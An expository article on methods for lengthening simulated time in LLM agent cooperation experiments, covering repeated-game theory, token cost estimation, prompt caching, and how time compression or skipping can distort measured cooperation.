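# Techniques for extending simulated time horizons in agent cooperation experiments

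## What a long horizon is and why cooperation depends on it

Agent cooperation experiments place several AI agents in a shared situation, let them interact repeatedly, and record how much they cooperate. In most current work, a large language model makes the agents' decisions. Providers charge for each token, the unit of text the model reads and writes, so every decision costs money. Experimenters therefore tend to stop after a few dozen rounds. Trust between partners, revenge for an old wrong, and the decay of a shared institution can all take far longer. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) criticize simulations for rarely modeling institutional breakdown, coalition formation, or cultural drift.

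The horizon of an experiment is the stretch of simulated time over which agents interact and their choices can have consequences. Several techniques extend it without simulating every moment in full. Each can also change the behaviour under study, so a designer needs to know what a long horizon contributes to cooperation before leaving out any of the simulated time.

### The basic experiment

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of agent used in these experiments as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary computer code that builds each prompt, calls the model, carries out the answer and starts again. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever an agent "remembers" is text that the harness has put back into the prompt.

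*The Energy Society*, a small survival economy by Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), shows the loop compactly. Five agents live through 30 rounds, each representing a day. They use energy for every token they generate and shut down when their energy reaches zero. At the start of each day, the program draws 12 jobs. Each agent recommends an action to every agent, including itself, and then chooses its own: attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or stay idle. The program then determines the results, updates every agent's energy and memory, and starts the next day. An agent that has shut down can return only if another donates energy to it, which gives the others a reason to consider who may need whom later.

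Memory limits how much of this history can affect an agent's decisions. Each prompt in the Energy Society covers the agent's last ten rounds, a third of the 30-day run, so a donation made on day 5 has dropped out of the record by day 16. The donated energy is still there, but neither the donor's nor the recipient's own memory shows where it came from.

Other experiments use different stages. In *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), agents communicate, plan, act and update. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses a more open version in Smallville, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants. At every step, an agent perceives its surroundings, stores what it perceived, retrieves relevant memories, and either continues with its plan or reacts, often by starting a conversation.

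### Four measures of length

Papers call a run "long" in at least four senses: the time that passes inside the simulation, the number of decisions each agent makes, the amount of text the model processes (measured in tokens), and the real time the computers run. These measures can vary independently, but papers often mix them. For example, the comparison table in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) lists simulated days, hours and real-time days in a single row headed "Horizon".

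Simulated time is the easiest of the four to inflate. Smallville ran for two game days, and its agents plan in pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes per piece, fifteen waking hours contain 90 planned actions, so each agent has 180 over the run, not counting reactions or conversations. A ten-year simulation in which each agent decides once a month contains 120 decisions per agent. It covers about 1,800 times as much simulated time as the Smallville run but gives each agent a third fewer occasions to act.

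That ten-year run is an illustration, but *Agentopia* (2026) does follow 100 agents for ten simulated years. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, reports that these agents plan weekly. Each agent therefore makes 520 plans over the decade, besides the contacts and activities that follow from them. That is roughly three times as many plans as an agent makes in two days in Smallville.

Luo's own, much smaller version shows this separation within one system. Five agents ran for 52 simulated weeks in 33 to 40 real hours, and the first run produced 4,412 activity records, about 880 per agent. In a shorter test, Luo split each simulated day into four blocks, where the original has one slot for solo activity. The test still covered ten weeks but produced 2.72 times as many records per agent. Tokens were a further limit, and one of the three year-long runs ended after week 50 because its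 prompt exceeded the length the server allowed.

The first two measures are related by division. If the horizon is H and each step covers a time Δt, an agent that acts at every step makes H/Δt decisions, a ratio that also appears in the budget formula of *AgentSchool* (2026), a simulator for education research. *Sentipolis* (2026), for example, reports 36 steps of 20 minutes, or 12 hours. Even when the ratio is clear, what happens in a step may not match the time it covers. *Too Human to Model* (2025) notes that a conversation takes minutes and questions whether one conversation per yearly step can represent a whole year's change of mind. When a study reports "a simulated year", the number of decisions is the first thing to check, because agents need opportunities to act in order to retaliate or repair cooperation.

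### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory explains precisely why those future occasions matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two self-interested players who will never meet again therefore both defect, and each earns 1 when they could have had 3.

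Repeating the game changes the calculation. The discount factor, d, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can represent patience or the probability that another round takes place. With a 90% chance of continuing after each round, d = 0.9 and the game lasts ten rounds on average. Suppose both players use permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round.

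A player who goes on cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). A player who defects today earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d ≥ 0.5. For general payoffs, the condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At d = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At d = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection. The threat is credible because once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

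The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a seller who earns 3 from each honest sale, or 4 from a single dishonest one before the buyer leaves for good. Honesty is then at least as profitable as cheating when d is 0.25 or higher.

The discount factor d also depends on the length of a step. Suppose agents meet daily with d = 0.9, and a designer then lets one meeting stand for a week, keeping the payoffs in proportion. The discount factor from one meeting to the next is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Cooperation was comfortably stable before the change and falls just short of stable after it, although the calendar, the agents and the rules look the same.

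Experiments disagree on whether language models respond to d. In a game of donations and gossip, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99 and found that cooperation rose for most models, especially those built for extended reasoning. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed with the continuation probability. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), when each round had a 75% chance of being the last (d = 0.25), Google's Gemini defected unconditionally and OpenAI's model cooperated unconditionally. A designer can use the threshold to check that cooperation can be rational in an experiment, but not to predict what a given model will do. A model that ignores d may cooperate over a long horizon for reasons unrelated to the future.

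### What short runs miss

A short run can easily show prompt retaliation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) forced an opponent to defect in round 6 of a market game in which lower numbers are more cooperative. The agent retaliated by choosing 5.0, then returned to 3.75 when the opponent made amends in round 7.

Delayed retaliation is harder to observe in an experiment, and it also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a player can defect for k rounds before the other finds out, as might happen with a concealed breach of a fishing quota. The defector collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after, so the condition for cooperation becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. With k = 1, this is the old threshold. With k = 10, d must be at least 0.93, and a ten-round experiment would end before the first retaliation and show no penalty for defecting.

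Trust and debt build up slowly, and early rounds can give a misleading picture of how they will develop. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) ran the same collaborative task for 10 and for 30 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed about 15 tasks in 10 rounds and 80 in 30, more than five times as many in three times the rounds, while the number of messages it needed per task fell by more than half. GPT-5-mini completed 66 tasks in 10 rounds, close to DeepSeek-R1's 76, but only 123 in 30 rounds, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 215. Extrapolating from the short runs would have underestimated o3's 30-round total and overestimated GPT-5-mini's.

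Even two extra rounds of talk can reverse a finding. Wu and colleagues had 24 agents pick numbers in a game where matching choices raise the group's total winnings, and treated a smaller spread of choices as more cooperation. With GPT-4, the spread shrank as the agents talked for longer. With Claude 3 Sonnet, it shrank sharply after one round of talk, then widened through the third.

Cooperation can also fail when both players know which round is the last. Nothing done in that round can be punished later, so a self-interested player defects. Defecting in the second-to-last round then puts no later cooperation at risk, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on ten-round prisoner's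 dilemma games with an announced end and the payoffs given above. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. According to Affonso, human players typically end up between 10 and 20%.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the horizon was indefinite, but its contributions barely dropped in the last round, which the prompt explicitly identified. The paper suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models. Affonso's results only partly fit this explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of its generation, did not follow backward induction either.

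The final round affects average cooperation more in short runs. An agent that cooperates in 60% of earlier rounds and always defects in the last averages 54% over ten rounds and 59.4% over a hundred. Agents that aren't told which round is last may still guess that an experiment will stop at a round number. Hiding the last round also changes the theoretical benchmark, because backward induction applies only when everyone knows the final round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had to include a correction on this point. Its players did not know that the game would stop at round 15, so cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 up to the end did not contradict backward induction. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) ran both designs, one with a fixed, known end and one in which chance decided after each round whether to continue. Comparing the two lets a designer see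 how much of the cooperation depends on the possibility of further rounds.

### Artifacts, full-fidelity runs and the available techniques

An artifact is a feature of the results that comes from the technique rather than the agents' interaction. Smallville's memory system shows how one could arise. Park and colleagues rank memories partly by recency, with a score that is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since an agent last used the memory. At ten-minute steps, a memory last used ten steps ago keeps 99% of that score. If a designer stretched the step to a week and changed nothing else, the same memory would keep about 0.02%. Agents might then seem more forgiving only because the retrieval formula had pushed old grievances out of the prompt.

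Researchers can find artifacts of a simulation's implementation by varying the implementation while keeping the interaction fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs constant while varying the persona format, instruction framing and memory format, with 30 simulations per condition.

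Shortcuts in time are judged against a full-fidelity run, which uses the finest time step in the study, has the language model make every agent decision, and uses none of the shortcuts under test. This run shows how the simulation behaves without the shortcuts, but "full-fidelity" does not mean that it accurately represents real societies. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that accumulating text, selective retrieval and repeated summarising keep changing how simulated agents reason as a run goes on, and the first two can affect even a run without shortcuts.

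The techniques differ in what they shorten. Time compression makes each step stand for more simulated time, but agents still decide at every step. Time skipping moves the clock past a stretch in which agents make no decisions, and a rule or written summary fills the gap. Selective invocation calls the language model only when some trigger marks a decision as important, and a rule or stored policy handles the rest. A hierarchical summary keeps older history in shorter form. A surrogate is a model that takes less compute and imitates the decisions of a language-model agent or the behaviour of a whole population. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) uses surrogates for routine decisions and also reuses stored answers to repeated prompts. A checkpoint saves the agents and their world so that a researcher can start a fork, which is a new run from that point,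 usually with one thing changed. Persistent deployment runs agents in real time for days or months with their memory and surroundings intact, without shortening anything.

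## Estimating the cost of a full-length run

A designer can estimate the cost of a full-fidelity run before starting it, and the estimate shows which shortcuts would save enough to be worth their risk. One run costs

agents × steps × calls per step × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price).

Input tokens are the prompt, and output tokens are everything the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Output tokens cost more, by a factor of three to six across the ten models priced in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scanned financial records.

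In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, each agent makes four calls per round: a private plan, a public announcement, a final action and a reflection on the outcome. A game with five agents and ten rounds therefore takes 200 calls. The study ran 20 games in each of 126 conditions, for a total of 504,000 calls, 296 million input tokens and 76 million output tokens. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulator of everyday human behaviour, lists the small model GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the whole study would cost about $150, or six cents a game. Output makes up a fifth of the tokens but three-fifths of the bill, because the average prompt has fewer than 600 tokens.

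The factors in the formula also affect one another. A run of the Energy Society with five agents over 30 days needs at most 450 calls, since each agent makes up to three calls a day, the third only when it attempts a job. Hansen and colleagues give each agent its own last ten memory entries and the last five of every other agent, so prompts lengthen as the population grows. Each agent reads 30 entries in a population of five and would read 505 in a population of a hundred. Increasing the population twentyfold would therefore increase the total number of entries read about 340-fold.

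### Why history takes over the bill

A harness that gives an agent its full history must send that history again with every call. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has b tokens and each call adds g tokens of memory. Call number t then reads b + gt tokens, and T calls read

bT + g(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ bT + gT²/2.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. With b = 4,000, g = 200 and T = 5,000 (one call a day for almost fourteen years), a single agent uses 20 million tokens for the fixed part and 2.5 billion for the history. The history exceeds the fixed part after 2b/g calls, or 40 here. Doubling the run to 10,000 calls roughly quadruples total token use.

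Scaling up a short pilot in proportion to its length therefore underestimates the total. A 50-call pilot of the same agent reads about 450,000 tokens. Multiplying by 100 gives 45 million for the full run, but the true figure is 56 times that. A designer should instead use the pilot to measure b and g, then apply the formula. One pilot may not be enough, since *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that repeated runs of the same coding task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens. A simulation with a fixed number of calls per step should vary less, because coding agents decide how long to work.

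Sending the full history with every call can also exceed a model's context limit. The last prompt in the example has just over a million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit of one recent model, Kimi K2.7, as 256,000 tokens, which this agent would reach after 1,260 calls. Prices can rise before a prompt reaches the model's limit. GPT-5.6 Luna's input price doubles for any request above 272,000 tokens, so even if the model accepted every prompt, the higher price would apply from about call 1,340 onwards, bringing the total input cost to about $970.

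Capping the history at 20,000 tokens limits each call to reading 24,000 tokens. The full run then reads 120 million tokens, about a twentieth as many as without the cap. Reading them costs $24 at Luna's price. But the agent remembers only its last 100 calls out of 5,000, so an old betrayal disappears from the prompt unless a layered summary keeps some trace of it.

How much a cap matters depends on what the experiment measures. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) simulated survey respondents and varied the number of life events in each prompt from 1 to 50. The simulated answers matched the survey better as the number rose towards 20. Beyond that, the match did not consistently improve, but input tokens and run time kept increasing. A cap may matter more in experiments on retaliation, which can depend on one particular event from long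 ago, than in surveys, where an answer may need only a few relevant events.

### Agentopia's bill

*Agentopia*, the ten-year simulation of 100 agents, is close in size to the worked example. According to DAIR.AI's online summary, one run used 13.7 billion tokens and 567,000 calls. That is about 24,000 tokens per call and 567 calls per agent per simulated year, or about 11 a week. Over the decade, each agent averaged 5,670 calls and used 137 million tokens, slightly more than the agent with capped history above. If every call had instead added 200 tokens to a history that agents reread in full each time, the run would have used about 324 billion tokens.

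The price depends on how those tokens divide between input and output. The estimates below assume 500 output tokens per call, so input makes up 98% of the total. They use the list prices in *TreasuryQA Bench*, except for Luna's price, which comes from *E2SIM*. The last column assumes that the provider charges half the input at the lower rate for cached text, and excludes the cost of storing that text.

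| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One run, no caching | One run, half the input cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $59,300 | $33,800 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | $29,700 | $16,900 |
| DeepSeek | $0.30 / $1.20 | $4,400 | $2,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| GLM | $0.15 / $0.50 | $2,200 | $1,300 |

The choice of model alone changes the bill by a factor of 27. The assumed output length matters less, but if agents wrote 2,000 tokens per call within the same total, the uncached Opus bill would rise to about $73,000. A study also needs more than one run, and two conditions with ten runs each would cost about $43,000 on GLM and $1.2 million on Opus without caching.

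Other single runs have had bills of this size. A two-month particle-physics project, *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), used 23.5 billion tokens, which cost $18,023 at list prices, or 77 cents per million tokens, counting repeated reads of cached text. Agentopia's run would cost about $10,500 at the same average rate.

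### Savings before any shortcut

Prompt caching reduces the bill without changing what an agent reads. The provider stores its processing of a prompt, and when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, it charges less for that text. SyFI TraceLab, which analyses logs of coding agents, prices the repeated beginning of each call at the cache-read rate, new text at the input or cache-write rate, and output at its own rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, a million cached tokens cost $0.20 instead of $4, though storing them initially costs $5.

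Caching can save a lot of money. In one demonstration in *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a system of laboratory agents, 93% of the 11.6 million input tokens came from the cache, which reduced the input bill from $57.80 to $9.60. Poor cache use can make a run much more expensive. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon have the same list prices for input, cached input and output, yet an average attempt at *TreasuryQA Bench* cost $0.62 with Sol and $2.45 with Argon. Argon read about 911,000 uncached tokens per attempt, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of its bill.

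A society of agents may benefit less from caching than a single coding agent, because each agent has its own memory. The Opus price above is for a cache that lasts five minutes. If 100 agents take turns, an agent's history may expire before its next call, but the shared rules should stay cached because every call uses them. A harness should put the shared rules first, then the agent's history from oldest to newest, and the current situation last.

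The way a harness trims memory also affects the cache. For the earlier agent with 5,000 calls and a 20,000-token cap, assuming the cache survives between calls, the input costs about $400 at Opus prices if the harness drops the oldest entry before each call. Everything after the fixed part of the prompt shifts, so the provider charges full price for the history every time. The input costs about $30 if the harness instead lets the history grow from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens and then removes the oldest half, because most of each prompt stays the same from one call to the next. With this cheaper method, the agent's memory varies between its last 50 and its last 100 calls, so an experimenter should check that cooperation doesn't vary with it.

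Caching lowers the price of rereading history, but the amount reread still grows with the square of the horizon. Starting each call with a fresh, short prompt avoids that growth, although it saves less money than the token count suggests. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that start every call with a new context built by the harness. In a competing system, the coordinating agent kept one long session and read about 99,000 input tokens per call, compared with about 8,000 at the start of a fresh session. The fresh coordinator accounted for 0.24% of its system's tokens but 1.2% of the cost, because it could reuse little cached text. The long-running coordinator accounted for 8.4% of its system's tokens and 6.1% of the cost.

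Batching means sending the provider many requests together and accepting a delay in return for a discount. As a rough guide, Lilly Tech Systems' *Agent Workload Cost Simulator* estimates that caching and batching together often bring bills 50–90% below list price. Long simulations are awkward to batch because no agent can begin week 2 until week 1 is over. With one batch per simulated week and an hour's wait for each, 520 weeks would take almost 22 days. Repeated runs are independent, so a designer can send the same week of 20 runs in one batch.

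The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller model, but this changes the experiment unless the smaller model is the one under study. Affonso's comparison of 25 models showed that they cooperate at very different rates when given the same payoffs. Even on ordinary tasks, a cheaper model doesn't always produce better results for the same money. With $100 to spend, Zhang and colleagues got a better result from GPT-5.4 mini than from GPT-5.5 when agents translated a program into another language, but a worse one when they optimised low-level code.

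### One long run or several shorter ones

A designer with a fixed budget can also split it across parallel sessions. Liu and colleagues gave a coding agent 100 million tokens for a shape-packing problem, used either in one session or across several, and kept the best solution. On the Elo scale used in chess, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one and 355 points higher than ten, which corresponds to expected win rates of 82% and 89%.

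The study chose three sessions because it found that, after 38 million tokens, continuing a session gained less than starting a new one. Its stated rule rounds 100/38 down, which would give two sessions, but three was the best of the six divisions it tested. One explanation it offers is that agents commit to an approach early in a session and then find it hard to abandon.

For a cooperation experiment, that kind of commitment may be the result of interest. A society that settles early into mutual distrust and never leaves it is evidence about how institutions form, and keeping only the "best" of three societies would hide it. Several runs are still useful here because they show how often each outcome occurs. They can also use fewer tokens than one long run. With full history, five runs of 1,000 calls read 520 million tokens, against 2.52 billion for one run of 5,000 calls. Once history has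 a cap, this saving almost disappears because every call reads about the same number of tokens.

Shorter runs cannot show anything that happens after they end. On four software tasks, the system built by Zhang and colleagues trailed the best competitor at 175 million tokens and led at 700 million, although each method had only one run per task. An experimenter who had split the larger budget into four runs of 175 million tokens would have ranked the two systems in the opposite order. For slow processes such as institutional decay, at least some runs must cover the whole horizon.

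### Which measures of length to report

Zhang and colleagues measure the horizon in cumulative tokens, the total input and output over a run. They prefer this to elapsed time, which depends on how much work happens in parallel. In their tests, 15 agents working in parallel used a billion tokens in about 15 hours, while one agent took 98 hours.

Cumulative tokens measure spending well but social interaction poorly. In the example, the agents with full and capped history both make 5,000 decisions, but the one with full history reads 21 times as many tokens. Tokens can also accumulate while agents do very little. In one run of a competing research system, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens, and the agents went on to use a billion. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents did nothing but write text.

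Token totals also depend on whether they include cached input. One of Liu and colleagues' Kimi sessions totalled 100 million tokens counting cached input and only about 3 million excluding it. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, usefully separates uncached input, cache reads and cache writes where its logs allow.

A paper on long-run cooperation should therefore report simulated time, decisions per agent, elapsed time, and cumulative tokens in those categories plus output. It should also give the average prompt length near the start and end of the run to show whether history was still growing. Logged tokens are accurate enough for estimating cost. In *E2SIM*, the real bills were only about 2% below the estimates.

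### Where each saving enters the formula

Longer steps, such as Agentopia's weekly cycle, reduce the number of steps in a run. Selective invocation reduces the number of language model calls. OASIS, a social-media simulation described by van Duijn and colleagues, supports up to a million agents partly because many actions don't require a call. Summaries and caps shorten the prompt, while surrogates and shared beginnings reduce the remaining cost. A fork adds cost only for the time simulated after its checkpoint.

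Combining these techniques can save less than their separate results suggest. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) tested two of them in a three-person town over two simulated days. Reusing stored plans cut token use to 40.2% of the original, and compressing agents' memories of one another cut it to 58.6%. Using both would have cut it to about 24% if their effects were independent, but the measured figure was 31.1%. One likely reason is that reusing plans eliminated some of the calls that compression would have shortened.

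Longer simulated steps mean fewer calls, but the saving depends on how much history the agents reread. Halving the number of calls cuts the cost of history by three-quarters if agents reread everything at each call, but only by about half if the history is capped.

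## Making each step stand for more time, or skipping time

Time compression and time skipping can both greatly reduce the number of calls. Moving from weekly to monthly steps cuts calls by about three-quarters, and moving from weekly to yearly steps cuts them by 98%. Suppose five agents share a lake and set their catches once a month. Letting them set a catch once a quarter is compression, because they still decide at every step. Having them fish from March to May and then telling them it is September is skipping, because a rule or a written summary has to fill in the missing months.

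When each step stands for more time, agents take longer in simulated time to react to one another. Skipping time prevents them from reacting at all during the gap, so whoever writes the rule or summary that covers it decides what happened, such as whether anyone broke a promise over a skipped summer.

### Step lengths in existing simulations

The agents in Smallville plan in blocks of 5 to 15 minutes, short enough for a conversation to take up a realistic part of the day. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which uses much longer steps. Each round stands for a month, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

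In the fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent.

Most of the models available in 2024 could not keep the resource alive for all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%) across the fishery and two scenarios with the same arithmetic. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run.

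Newer models have replaced all of these, but *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both kept the 12-month limit. In another extension, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents govern themselves with penalties, transfers and expulsions. Self-government raised the survival rate of intact communities by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not support all five agents.

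GovSim calls each round a month, but the program doubles the stock once per round whatever the round is called. Renaming the rounds "years" would produce a 12-year simulation with the same number of decisions and almost the same text. Giving rounds a longer label extends the time horizon meaningfully only if other parts of the simulation, such as growth rates or the time it takes to discover a breach, are defined in calendar time rather than in rounds.

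Agentopia runs in weekly cycles. According to Luo, agents plan the week, contact one another and schedule meetings, carry out activities, and review how things went. The program then settles the results. Because each day holds only one solo activity, which may recur on several weekdays, much of the time compression happens within the day.

The number of weeks in a simulated year is also a setting. The estimate of 520 plans per agent in a decade assumes 52 weeks a year, as in Luo's port. With 12-week years, a decade would contain 120 plans per agent. Comparing *Agentopia*'s ten years with another study therefore requires checking the number of weeks per year in the simulation's configuration.

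### Rescaling the world to a longer step

A designer who lengthens the step has to convert every rate in the simulation. Growth factors multiply, so a stock that doubles each month grows eightfold in a quarter. Probabilities compound, so a 2% monthly risk that an agent leaves becomes a yearly risk of 21.5%, not 24%. Regular payoffs grow with the number of weeks in the step, but a one-off fine should stay the same size. A memory limit of ten entries covers ten weeks with weekly steps and ten months with monthly steps, unless the designer restates the limit in simulated time.

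Quantities with a threshold need particular care. Suppose agents use one unit of energy a day and shut down at zero. With weekly steps, the program subtracts seven units at once, and an agent with five units left shuts down before another agent can donate energy.

Making each step longer may change the dilemma even if the rates are converted correctly. If GovSim's agents fished once a quarter and the remaining fish then grew eightfold, a full lake would support a catch of 87.5 tons, because the remaining 12.5 tons would grow back to 100. That is 350 tons a year, compared with 600 when the agents fish monthly. The yearly catch is lower because regrowth starts from a much smaller stock, and each harvest also leaves the lake closer to collapse than a monthly harvest would.

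Alternatively, the program can still update the stock monthly within each quarter. Each agent names a monthly catch once, and the program applies it three times. The sustainable yield is again 600 tons a year, but the agents can't respond until the quarter ends. If one agent takes 20 tons a month while the other four take 10 each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. With monthly decisions, the others would have seen the stock at 80 tons and could have cut their catches or confronted the agent responsible.

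### How locked moves remove cooperation

The same delay affects the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players interact every week with d = 0.9, but the simulation lets them change their moves only every k weeks. A defector then gains for k weeks before the other player can retaliate, just as when a defection is concealed. Defecting is worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d), compared with 3/(1 − d) for steady cooperation, so cooperation again requires dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

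| Weeks per locked step | dᵏ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 30 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 30 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 30 | 28.7 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30 | 30.9 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 30 | 39.8 |

Switching from monthly to quarterly steps removes the cooperative equilibrium, even though the players' patience and weekly payoffs stay the same. A designer who used quarterly steps to simulate ten years might conclude that cooperation fails over long horizons, when the step length had caused the failure. The longest step that still supports cooperation depends on the payoffs. Quarterly steps, which give a discount factor of 0.254, would still just support honesty for a seller who needs only 0.25.

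Lowering the reward for defecting can restore the equilibrium, but with quarterly steps T would have to fall from 5 to below 3.7, which makes the dilemma much milder. It is usually better to let agents submit a conditional plan, such as "cooperate until the other defects, then defect", which the program carries out week by week. Agents can then retaliate after one week while still needing only one call each per quarter, but they can respond only to events they foresaw. The program could instead call an agent early when its partner defects, but this would require extra calls.

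Longer steps can also make cooperation look more stable than it is, because agents have fewer chances to defect by accident. Language models choose partly at random. If each decision carries a 1% chance of accidental defection, a pair of agents with weekly steps makes 208 decisions over two years and has an 88% chance of at least one accident. With quarterly steps, the pair makes 16 decisions and the chance is 15%. Under permanent retaliation, a single accident ends cooperation. Some models hardly respond to the discount factor, so the fall in accidents could affect cooperation more than the weaker deterrent does. A designer therefore can't assume that compression always lowers measured cooperation.

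### Conversations that stand for a year

Researchers can use game theory to calculate the effect of slower retaliation, but they have no similar way to calculate how much a conversation should change an agent's mind when a step covers a year.

*Too Human to Model* illustrates this problem with a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a standard account of how innovations spread. In the rule-based version, an agent may adopt a product each year because of advertising, with probability p, or by imitating its neighbours, with a probability that rises with the share of them who already have it. This version is easy to convert to a different step length. For example, a yearly p of 1% becomes a monthly p of about 0.084%.

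The thought experiment then replaces the rules with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, a technology enthusiast, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. If Novy and Stony talk once a year, nothing in their conversation corresponds to p, so the designer has no number to convert. The designer could let a few minutes of talk represent a year of changing opinions, which the paper calls cognitive compression. Alternatively, the agents could talk at a natural pace, but this may cost too much and produce mostly trivial text.

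Cognitive compression then forces the designer to intervene further. When agents have only one conversation a year, the designer must limit its length, keep it on topic and make sure it ends in a decision. The paper warns that such a simulation moves from "modelling decisions" towards "staging decisions". This is a particular concern in cooperation experiments, since the small talk a designer removes may be how agents come to trust one another.

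The 2025 preprint of *Too Human to Model* partly defended compression by suggesting that most real interactions barely affect anyone's outlook, so the fact that two people met may matter more than what they said. The corresponding passage in the 2026 journal version says instead that cognitive compression has no established method or validation criteria.

The argument is a thought experiment without simulation runs, so it supports the claim that compression needs a justification but doesn't measure how far compression distorts a particular result. The mismatch should also be smaller where people make decisions at long intervals. If a fishing cooperative meets once a month to set quotas, one simulated meeting per month can represent one real meeting, whereas a monthly conversation between neighbours who see each other every day has to represent about thirty. A good starting point for the length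 of a step is therefore the interval at which the people or organisations could notice a breach and respond to it.

### Telling agents how much time has passed

Agents can account for elapsed time only if the prompt mentions it. Without dates, a quarrel from last year and one from yesterday are just consecutive entries in the record. The sample prompt in *Too Human to Model* states how many years have passed since the technology's release. A designer can also date every memory and state how much time has passed since the last decision.

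Models may not respond sensibly to this information. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests a related ability in personal assistants. Its tasks take place in a world with its own virtual clock, where things change between prompts and the assistant must decide when to act. The paper reports that pass rates decline over time, and its suggested improvements include checking the world again without a prompt and keeping earlier commitments late in a task. Having the harness list what has changed after a skip is therefore safer than expecting agents to look.

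*VibeLifeBench* tests whether assistants keep up with a changing world, but not whether an agent gives an old grievance less weight than a fresh one. A designer can check this with a small test before a long run. The test uses one record in which a partner defected once and then made amends, and changes only the sentence that states how long ago this happened: a day, a month or five years. The designer asks the agent for its next move many times in each version, keeping the payoffs and the number of remaining rounds fixed.

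If the cooperation rate is the same in all versions, stating the elapsed time has no measurable effect on this decision, and the simulation can't rely on dates alone to produce forgiveness. It is also useful to compare "one year" with "365 days", because a difference between them would mean that the model is responding to the wording.

### Filling in a skipped stretch

Before skipping time, a designer has to decide what state the world will be in after the gap. Ordinary code can update stocks, wages and debts at the original step length without using tokens. It should also handle promises that fall due and punishments that expire. Each agent then needs a memory of the gap that contains only what it could have learned. If one agent secretly broke a quota in July, the others' September prompts should not mention it.

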